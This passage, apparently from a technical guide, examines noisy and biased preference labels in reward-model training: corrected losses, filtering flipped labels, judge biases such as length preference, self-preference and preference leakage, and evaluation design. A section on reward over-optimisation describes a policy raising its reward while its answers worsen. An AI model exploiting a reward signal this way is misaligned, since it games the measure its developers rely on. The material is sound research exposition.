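If 10% of all labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, every pair keeps its correct order. But if the errors all fall on the eighth of pairs where the better answer is much shorter, 80% of the labels there are wrong. For such a pair with p = 0.95, q is 0.23 and the learned gap is −1.21, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

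Machine labels can also distort scores without being wrong. If 70% of people prefer A, human labels lead to a gap of 0.85 between the scores of A and B. A judge that always picks A produces unanimous labels, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap widens. Only the shared weights and the short training keep the gap finite. The resulting gap overstates the preference, and a policy trained on these scores will be pushed towards A as if everyone preferred it. Training on the judge's probabilities instead of its choices avoids this, if those probabilities are accurate.

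In an experiment in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reversing 30% of UltraFeedback's machine-made labels lowered the reward model's calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. The noise pulled the model's overconfident predictions towards 50%, closer to its actual accuracy.

### Experiments with added noise

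Accuracy on test pairs changes little until a large share of the labels is wrong. In the same study, it dropped little until about 30% of labels were reversed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy of 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of the labels replaced at random, 75.7% with half replaced and 53.2% with all replaced. A randomly replaced label is still correct about half the time, so replacing half the labels reverses roughly a quarter of them. Studies with the same reported noise rate may therefore have quite different shares of wrong labels.

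*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a reward model that writes an evaluation before scoring reached higher peak accuracy with 10% to 20% of labels reversed than with none. The paper attributes this to mild noise disrupting superficial patterns. In the same experiment, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fell to chance accuracy when 50% of labels were reversed.

Wrong labels can damage a reward model while barely changing its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half the labels reversed at random. For the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points but changed the ranking in 11% of test pairs. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were reversed for this model, and 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. The formula predicts halving at between 15% for pairs with p = 0.95 and 25%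 for near-ties, so the larger model was more robust than expected.

Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks of the model trained with half the labels reversed were no better than random ones. That model's own scores still rose as it chose from more responses, so rising reward is no evidence that the responses are improving.

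Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how wrong labels affect policies. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, so they knew which labels were wrong, and trained a much smaller policy with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the policy's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half its comparisons at 45% wrong labels, but became worse than the starting model at 50%.

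The information formula helps explain the sudden decline. Compared with perfect labels, a nearly tied pair needs about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. More data can make up for a lot of random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend that theory predicts still appeared when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noise-free choice, although the theory requires more comparisons in that case.

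Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: random reversals, reversals that are more common on close pairs, and reversals caused by random errors in the scores of individual responses. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate. Mistakes that depend on the pair can still be dangerous, since the study tested none that consistently favour a feature such as length or make the wrong label more likely than the right one.

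### Changing the loss

Label smoothing is the simplest remedy. It treats every label as slightly uncertain. With P as the reward model's probability for the chosen response, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α) log P − α log(1 − P)

On a pair with unanimous labels, the smoothed loss is lowest at P = 1 − α, so an α of 0.1 limits the gap to about 2.2. Smoothing stops the gap from growing without limit, but it does not correct wrong labels. On average, it has the same effect as reversing a further share α of the labels at random. In the example with q = 0.77, an α of 0.1 lowers the learned gap from 1.21 to 0.92, further from the true gap of 2.94.

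A developer who knows the error rate can correct the loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, and the same formula works for reward models:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the loss on the correct label because the terms for the wrong label cancel. If a fraction e of the labels are reversed and the uncorrected model learns a probability q, the corrected model learns (q − e) / (1 − 2e). With e = 0.2, this turns 0.77 back into 0.95. The correction restores the size of the gap but not the information lost to the reversals, so the estimate is still less certain than one learned from correct labels.

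The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the developer assumes 10% when the true rate is 20%, the corrected probability is 0.84 and the gap is 1.64, still too small. If the developer assumes 25%, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.04, and training pushes the gap up without limit. The gap can also grow without limit at the correct rate if the model memorises individual pairs, because the subtracted term keeps lowering the loss as the gap grows. The guide suggests error rates of 5% to 20% for most human annotation, well below the 39% estimated for HH-RLHF.

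Training with a symmetric loss does not require knowing the error rate. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label add up to the same constant for every comparison. Random reversals at error rate e then scale the average loss by 1 − 2e and add a constant, which leaves the best ranking unchanged. However, such a loss teaches the order of two responses rather than the size of the gap between them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) includes a test on images of handwritten digits, which is probably simpler than real preference data. The reward was the digit itself, and 10% to 40% of labels were reversed.

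All these corrections assume that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, broke this assumption by reversing labels according to response length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. When they reversed 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. General-purpose safeguards did not help either in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A stronger divergence penalty did not reduce the harm from noise, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results worse.

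### Dropping or reversing suspect pairs

If a developer can tell which labels are probably wrong, it makes sense to treat those pairs differently. Reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. RLTHF reverses the labels that conflict most with its reward model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for such a group in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. On separate validation pairs, GPT-4's choices matched 95.6% of the labels where this average was highest, 54.4% where it was near zero and 16.4%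 where it was lowest.

The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the lowest averages produced models that were worse than guessing, but reversing the labels in those tenths produced useful models. The next two tenths produced models that performed close to chance. The tenth with the highest averages did not produce the best model, because the loss quickly fell towards zero and the model learned surface patterns. Very easy pairs can therefore cause overfitting even when their labels are right. Label smoothing helped with this problem.

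On the original validation set, the reward model trained on uncorrected labels had a higher peak accuracy than those trained on corrected labels. A test set labelled in the same way as the training data contains the same kinds of mistakes, so a model that has learned those mistakes is marked correct for repeating them. When measured against GPT-4's labels, the corrected models were more stable and did better overall. GPT-4 also preferred the policies trained with the corrected reward models, clearly for harmful prompts and by a smaller margin for ordinary requests.

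In Wu's experiments, reversing the 30% of HH-RLHF labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23% of them. This is surprising because mistakes on the clearest pairs should push the scores furthest in the wrong direction. It also seems to conflict with the gains that Wang and colleagues obtained by reversing low-margin pairs, though the two studies may have measured margins differently. Both studies show that the effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on, but together they give no consistent rule for which pairs to protect.

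Detecting mistakes is also much harder in some settings. Cho and colleagues developed a method that nudges the policy in a harmful direction and gives less weight to pairs whose margin collapses. They tested it with 20% of labels reversed at random. Labels were reversed in 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, compared with 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth. Reversing all the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth would therefore make about 70% of them wrong. Dropping that fifth would lower the overall error rate only from 20% to 17.5%, and for nearly tied pairs the loss of data would slightly outweigh the gain. Reducing the weight of suspect pairs is more sensible when detection is this weak, and it did improve the trained policies.

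Filtering out pairs with a small gap works only if mistakes are more common on those pairs. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with a confidence above 80% helped against both kinds of noise where this was true, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were reversed at random. Their filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer who has to estimate the gaps should expect a smaller benefit.

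### Estimating the error rate from a human sample

The most direct way to find the error rate is to have people check a random sample of the automatic labels. If careful annotators find 16 mistakes in 200 pairs, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. At $1.30 per label, the check costs $260, or $780 with three annotators per pair. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs. The sample has to come from the labels the developer will use, after any filtering.

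A sample of 200 pairs contains only about ten from a group that makes up 5% of the data, so a developer who suspects errors in a particular group should sample it separately.

Annotators should also choose a response before they see the automatic label. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses and, on some trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 cases, and many justified the choice they had not made. Reviewers who are asked only to confirm a label may accept a wrong one just as easily.

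Even a small check of the data can catch a major labelling failure. Wu recounts that a bug corrupted the scores in UltraFeedback, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release.

### The limit on savings in evaluation

Human samples can also correct a judge's estimate of how good a policy is. Suppose a judge prefers a new policy to an old one in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge prefers it in 72% and people in 64%. The judge appears to be 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 62%. This method, prediction-powered inference, uses the formula

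estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the small set

The estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is, because the human sample is random. The 10,000 machine labels serve only to make it more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much more. With yes-or-no judgements and a uniformly random human sample, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

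1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. More machine labels cannot raise this limit.

If a policy wins about half its comparisons and the judge errs equally often in both directions, 80% agreement gives a ρ of 0.6. The 200 human labels are then as informative as at most 312 human labels would be without the judge. Raising that figure to 400 takes about 85% agreement, and raising it to 2,000 takes more than 97%.

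Dorner and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a judge can make each human label worth at most two labels used without the judge, if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is right about 90 of the answers. A judge that approves every answer fits this description but provides no help. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten right ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8.

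A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with them on 85% of answers, it could overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. Without a correction, it could therefore reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by almost 30 points.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the savings can reach a factor of four. Sampling some kinds of question more heavily can also help, although in the paper's experiments the savings still rarely exceeded a factor of two for leading models.

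The theorem is about estimating an average, so it limits how cheaply a developer can confirm that the training worked. It does not limit how much a reward model can learn from machine labels. A model can learn a useful ranking even from labels that are too biased to measure a win rate.

### Combining cheap and careful labels

Human labels can also correct machine labels during training. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict the preferences of different users. They used true labels for 20% of the comparisons and a model's probabilities for the rest. Adding a correction based on prediction-powered inference changed results little for the average user but improved them for the users whom the policy served worst. The preferences were synthetic and the "human" labels came from the dataset, so the benefit with real annotators is unknown.

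Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between careful judgements and cheaper ones. In their setting, two AI models each predict an unknown value, such as how risky a post is. A person can investigate to find the true value, or just say which prediction seems closer, which costs less. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, uses an initial set of true values to estimate how informative each kind of judgement is for each kind of item, then divides the budget to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

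Quick comparisons are worth buying if they provide more information per dollar than investigations. For example, if an investigation costs ten times as much as a quick comparison but adds only four times as much information, some of the budget should go to comparisons. But comparisons cannot entirely replace true values that contain information the comparisons lack, because the variance grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

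Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, using guesses from two language models. For the same budget, the method estimated the link between politeness and hedging words such as "maybe" more precisely than buying only true ratings did. The researchers derived the quick comparisons from the human ratings, so the comparisons contained none of the mistakes that hurried annotators would make. The method estimates a single statistic, and nobody has shown that the same division of a budget would be best for training a reward model.

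## Systematic biases in automatic labels

Systematic biases, unlike random mistakes, teach a reward model something false, and they can do so even when every label is correct. If the chosen response always comes from the larger of two models, every feature that distinguishes that model's writing predicts the label, including length and layout.

### Learning the source instead of the quality

A reward model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that merely correlates with quality in its training pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives length, an agreeable tone and flattery as examples. Such a model does well on test pairs built like its training pairs but badly on pairs where the feature no longer correlates with quality.

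Curci and colleagues work out how strong a shortcut can be when all pairs come from one large and one small model. Suppose the large model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the small model in a share p_r. If the two write independently, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither has them, finds the chosen response with probability

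½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

With shares of 70% and 20%, the rule is right on 75% of pairs without using the content. The overall shares can also hide stronger shortcuts within a topic. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of chat answers, and the small model does the reverse. If the topics are equally common, bullet points don't predict the label overall, but a reward model that can distinguish mathematics from chat can use them to get 80% of pairs right in each topic.

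Length was an obvious shortcut in some of their datasets but not in others:

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen response longer | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | The same models | 55% | 64 characters |
| Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 0.6B | 82% | 510 characters |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 characters |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 characters |

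The OLMo pairs also gave weak training results, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Curci and colleagues described answers to school mathematics problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, and trained a simple classifier on these features alone. The classifier scored a random chosen answer higher than a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

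During DPO training, policies also distinguished chosen from rejected responses about 27% more accurately on single-pair data than on the original dataset, without a matching gain on benchmarks. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because pairs with a wider true quality gap would also be easier to distinguish. Nobody repeated the training with the formatting differences removed, and the study did not train separate reward models.

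Human labels can contain the same shortcut. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,625 pairs of written descriptions of the emotions in a video. The descriptions in each pair came from different models, and people had picked the more accurate one. A simple classifier that received only the descriptions' lengths and the models' names scored 65.8 on a measure that can be read like accuracy. Judges with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 66.5 to 67.2, although they received the descriptions themselves and some also received the video.

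The fine-tuned judges did not receive the models' names, but the models can be identified by their writing style. A word-counting classifier identified which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time. In about a third of the pairs, people had preferred the description from the model that usually loses. The judges chose the usual winner in 63% to 80% of those pairs. Some models do write better descriptions, so choosing the usual winner is often right. But this does not help rank two responses from the same model, which a reward model has to do when it is used to train a policy.

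### Matching, mixing and filtering

Matching the lengths of the two responses removes only one shortcut. When Yang and colleagues kept the 310 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%, the score of a rule based on length alone fell from 56.1 to 40.0, but a rule based on the models' names still scored 63.6, and the fine-tuned judges stayed at about 65. Some filters strengthen a shortcut. ALMoST's length filter removed failed generations but also made longer responses more likely to be chosen.

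Drawing responses from more models helps because a model that often uses bullet points then writes some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones. This may be why most of the student models that Curci and colleagues trained did better with responses from nine models than from two. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, length still predicts the label no matter how many models a developer adds.

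Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the sources so that each model wins as often as it loses against every other model. Knowing which model wrote a response then doesn't help predict whether it wins. This balancing is impossible when the source determines the label, because the larger model always wins. It requires a judge or a person to label the pairs first.

Another solution is to take both responses from the same source. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) take a generated video and make a worse version that differs in one property. For example, they shuffle segments of the clip, repeat frames so that the motion stutters, or change one detail of the prompt and generate the video again. Five of their eight kinds of change use the same generator for both videos, and the other three use a weaker one for the worse version. People checked only 45 pairs of each kind and agreed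 with the intended label on 96% overall.

The researchers trained a reward model on 160,000 of these pairs. They compared it with VideoReward, which has the same design and size but learned from a larger set of human labels. The table shows accuracy on four sets of human preferences:

| Training data | VBench-2.0 | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 56.3% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
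| Constructed pairs | 60.1% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 61.2% |
| Human labels, then constructed pairs | 63.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

MJ-Bench-Video has only 116 pairs, so the differences there may be due to chance. VBench-2.0 includes two generators that were missing from VideoReward's training data. VideoReward rated these two below their human win rates and rated the two generators that were in its training data above theirs, which would be expected if it had learned to recognise generators. The constructed pairs mostly avoided this problem, but they did not replace human labels on the other benchmarks.

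People also compared videos from generators trained with these reward models. The generator trained with the constructed-pairs model won 55% of its comparisons, and the one trained with VideoReward won 43%.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts from constructed pairs. After training on these pairs, the models recognised 85% to 90% of shuffled clips on new prompts, compared with 61% for VideoReward. The test clips were shuffled in the same way as the training clips, so part of this gain may come from recognising the editing method rather than from judging motion better.

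Other methods change the training instead of the pairs. Ye and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One requires a larger score gap when the two responses are alike in listed features such as length and tone, which gives more weight to pairs where those features cannot explain the label. The other penalises any correlation between the scores and the features. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the developer has to know which features to list. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) alters responses during training without changing their meaning, and gives less weight to pairs whose score gap then shifts or reverses.

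Before training, a developer can also test how well style alone predicts the labels. The benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) did fairly well on such a test, because classifiers that used only style features reached at most 65% accuracy on its pairs. If such a classifier is nearly as accurate as the reward model, the reward model may have learned little besides style.

### Length, self-preference and preference leakage

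A language-model judge can prefer a response from either source, so its labels do not automatically create these shortcuts. But judges have their own biases, and swapping the order of the responses does not reveal most of them.

The best-known bias is a preference for longer responses. When Geng and colleagues replaced labels based on model size with labels from GPT-4o, only about a fifth of the labels changed, but the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer. They think the likely cause is GPT-4o's preference for length.

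Whether longer responses are worse depends on the data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that the wordier response tended to be preferred in the Nectar dataset and rejected in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. A fixed length penalty would therefore help on PPE Best-of-K but hurt on Nectar.

Judges may also favour their own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared AlpacaEval 2, which a version of GPT-4 judges, with LMArena, where users vote. GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2. This result covers only one model, and a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models often claim to have written text that they consider better. In pairwise tests, differences in how well models recognised their own text correlated strongly with differences in how often they preferred it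 (R² of 0.61 to 0.89). To separate self-preference from quality, people have to judge the same responses.

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models that learned from it or from a related model. To measure it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For two students, the leakage score measures how far each one's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

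The score depended strongly on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These are averages for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, both based on Mistral 7B:

| Relation of the judge to the data's author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

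The score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. Either judge could still be biased, because the measure compares the two with each other, and any preference they share cancels out.

The result most relevant to automatic labels is a lower score of 5.2%, measured when the teachers only labelled pairs and the students learned from those labels with DPO. At that score, a student gets about 53% of its wins from its own teacher and 47% from the other. Teachers pass on far more of their style by writing answers than by choosing between them.

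The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, so the bias does not seem to depend on deliberate recognition. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the leakage score between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human labels, correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced another measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but special instructions in the prompt did not help. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

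### Wide gaps in training, close calls in use

A policy in training produces few pairs that are easy to label, because its responses to a prompt share one style and are often similar in quality. Suppose the gap in true score between two responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then 68% of pairs have a gap below 1, and only 0.3% have a gap above 3. Among 16 responses, the best two are on average 0.34 apart, and people would prefer the better one 58% of the time. If a reward model is trained only on gaps above 3, its training data contains almost nothing like the comparisons that determine which response wins.

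The benchmark by Li and colleagues shows how uneven a reward model's abilities can be. When a smaller generator made the worse video, the best of nine reward models chose correctly 90% of the time. On shuffled clips, the best one was right only 61% of the time. People were right every time on these clips, so the models' errors can't be explained by the videos being close in quality. The reward models had learned from videos that differed in many ways, and could do well on them without using the order of events.

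RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of text responses, makes a similar separation. It contains each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in the hard pairs. A reward model that relies on length and layout does very well on the easy pairs and can do worse than guessing on the hard ones. Scores of 95%, 80% and 50% on the easy, normal and hard pairs would average 75%, which would hide the weakness on the hard pairs.

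Even the overall scores on RM-Bench can reverse a ranking from RewardBench. In Liu and colleagues' results for open reward models, Skywork's 2024 model scored 93.1 on RewardBench and 64.7 on RM-Bench, while OffsetBias, which also has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 and 71.3. A newer Skywork model of the same size, trained on the 26 million checked pairs, scored 93.7 and 82.6, which is almost the same as the 2024 model on RewardBench but almost 18 points higher on RM-Bench. A model trained on largely automatic labels can therefore do well on harder tests when the labels are carefully checked, though the newer model also has a different base, which may explain some of the gain.

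*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

Some of that drop comes from the change in format from pairs to sets of four. If a reward model ranks 95.1% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it puts the correct response first in 86% of sets of four. INF-ORM scored 95.1 on RewardBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2. Errors within a set are probably not independent, which would make the effect of the format smaller, so harder material accounts for at least half of the drop.

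The results also varied widely by type of question. The best model overall scored 98.4 on the part of the benchmark where the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, but 66.3 on a part where only one response follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". The first part resembles the easy pairs that developers construct, so a test made up entirely of such pairs would have made the reward model look nearly perfect.

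A third part tests how the reward model scores equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. The model should score each of them above any wrong answer, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct ones. If every training pair has a clear winner, the training data contain no examples of two equally good responses.

### Reward over-optimisation

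Reward over-optimisation happens when training raises a policy's reward while the true quality of its responses falls. Poor coverage and shortcuts both make it more likely, and it can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose that, other things being equal, an answer of L hundred words is worth 2L − L²/2 to readers, which makes 200 words ideal. The training pairs compare one-line answers with 100-word answers, and the longer answer wins. A reward model can fit these pairs perfectly by giving 1.5 points for every hundred words.

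| Length of the answer | Value to readers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 words | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 300 words | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 400 words | 0 | 6.0 |

At first, training against this reward model improves the policy. Once answers exceed 200 words, they get worse while the reward keeps rising, and at 400 words readers value them no more than a one-line answer. Checking the training labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct. The divergence penalty slows the drift but does not correct the reward. New human comparisons of 200-word answers with 400-word answers would correct it, which is one reason to keep buying labels for the current policy's responses.

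Benchmark scores only partly predict how a reward model will behave under this pressure. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the results correlated closely with the models' RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). They then trained the same policy against 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

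Best-of-N selection can only choose among responses the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards new kinds of response. This may be why a fixed test predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-N selection. Because of this shift, a developer also cannot judge a set of automatic labels from the reward model's test accuracy alone.

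### Whose preferences the labels express

No label is simply correct for a contested pair, and a judge's choice reflects how it weighs different qualities. Cao and colleagues asked 21 language-model judges to choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs and to compare them on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities.

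For one pair of home workout plans, the 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better. All of them found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful, but they disagreed about which quality mattered more. Seven people who compared 21 selected cases also had lower agreement on the winner (58%) than on the separate qualities (93%).

When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so some of their disagreements may come from difficulty checking facts rather than from different priorities.

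To estimate each judge's priorities, the researchers predicted its choices from its separate comparisons. Priorities differed even between models from the same family. Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change which qualities a dataset rewards, even if both judges agree equally well with people on average.

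A developer can correct for this with a modest number of labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's separate comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, only some of which came from humans. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested. The new weights reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the labels, so the developer still has to choose whose preferences to use.

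Reward models have particular trouble with preferences about writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on subjective judgements of creative and other writing in English and Chinese. Models that output only a score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, statistically no better than guessing. Models that write an evaluation first did considerably better.

### Choosing whom to ask

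A judge that predicts some people's preferences well can be poor at predicting others', and average accuracy hides the difference. In an October 2026 study, Ding and colleagues investigated how to divide a limited number of human labels among people. A small model first predicts each person's choice in every pair. Write p for its probability that the person prefers response A, and μ for the average probability from three larger models. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

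μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model gives A a probability p of 0.5, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. If it gives A 90% while the larger models give A only 30%, the expected error is 0.57. The method therefore sends likely confident mistakes to people before it sends pairs where p is close to 0.5.

It also weighs who would benefit. The priority of a pair is approximately

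expected error × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here U measures how accurate a person's labels already are, from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group. A lower ρ gives more priority to people whose labels are less accurate. With ρ at −5, someone with a U of 0.8 gets 56% more priority than someone with a U of 0.9, other things being equal. After each choice, the method updates U for that person.

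With true labels for only 20% of the pairs, the trained policies gained 75% to 86% of the average improvement that true labels for every pair would bring. When pairs were chosen by the small model's uncertainty, with the same priorities, the policies gained only 40% to 49%. Schemes that send people only the pairs on which a judge has low confidence may have the same problem, since nobody checks the judge's confident mistakes. The first method has a similar weakness, because it misses mistakes that the larger models share.

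The choice of which people to prioritise affected the labels a lot but the policies only a little. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the human labels and raised their label accuracy score by 9 to 10 points, but made the labels somewhat worse for everyone else. After training, four settings changed each measure of how well the policies predicted preferences by at most 0.13 points. In this experiment, identifying incorrect labels mattered much more than choosing which people to favour.

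In a small check, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited a described person. The policy trained with 20% true labels had about the same average rank as the one trained with all of them, but came first in only 27% of cases, compared with 38%. Because the preferences were mostly synthetic, the study does not show whether the method would treat real groups more fairly.

### Designing a fair test

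An evaluation can share the faults of the labels it is meant to check. If one model family labels the training pairs and also judges the resulting policies, a policy can score higher by adopting that family's preferences. The leakage scores suggest how large this effect can be. When the judges had supplied only the labels, a student's win rate differed by about 5 points between the two judges. When they had also written the training answers, it differed by about 24 points. Many of the reported differences between labelling methods are smaller than that.

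A test set with too many easy pairs hides poor accuracy on the hard ones. If 90% of the pairs are easy and a reward model gets 97% of those right but guesses on the rest, it scores 92.3%. Raising its accuracy on the hard pairs from 50% to 70% would add only two points. In the video study, GenAI-Bench ranked nine reward models in the same order as a test of whether they could spot a smaller generator. None of the rankings from five existing benchmarks predicted which models could detect shuffled clips. Similar training data can add to the problem. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

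A fair comparison starts with equal total cost. If human labels cost $1.30 each and machine labels cost one cent, $13,000 buys either 10,000 human labels for one reward model or a mixture of 9,000 human and 130,000 machine labels for another. The budget for the mixture also has to cover the human labels used to set thresholds, write examples and check samples. A third reward model should use the same mixture, but with the pairs for human labelling chosen at random, to test whether sending people the hard pairs made any difference.

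People who did not label the training data should then compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote each one. Model judges from an unrelated family can add precision, but only people can show whether the policies have learned a preference that those judges share.

The reward models also need a separate score on hard pairs drawn from the current policies. People have to decide which pairs are hard, because selecting pairs by a judge's low confidence would leave out those it gets confidently wrong. For contested pairs, the test should compare the predicted split in preferences with the actual split instead of counting one side as correct.

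Such a test is affordable for ordinary chat data. Suppose two reward models disagree on a quarter of the hard pairs, and one is 5 percentage points more accurate than the other. A test with about 800 pairs would detect this difference four times out of five. Collecting three labels per pair, at $1.30 per label, would cost about $3,100.
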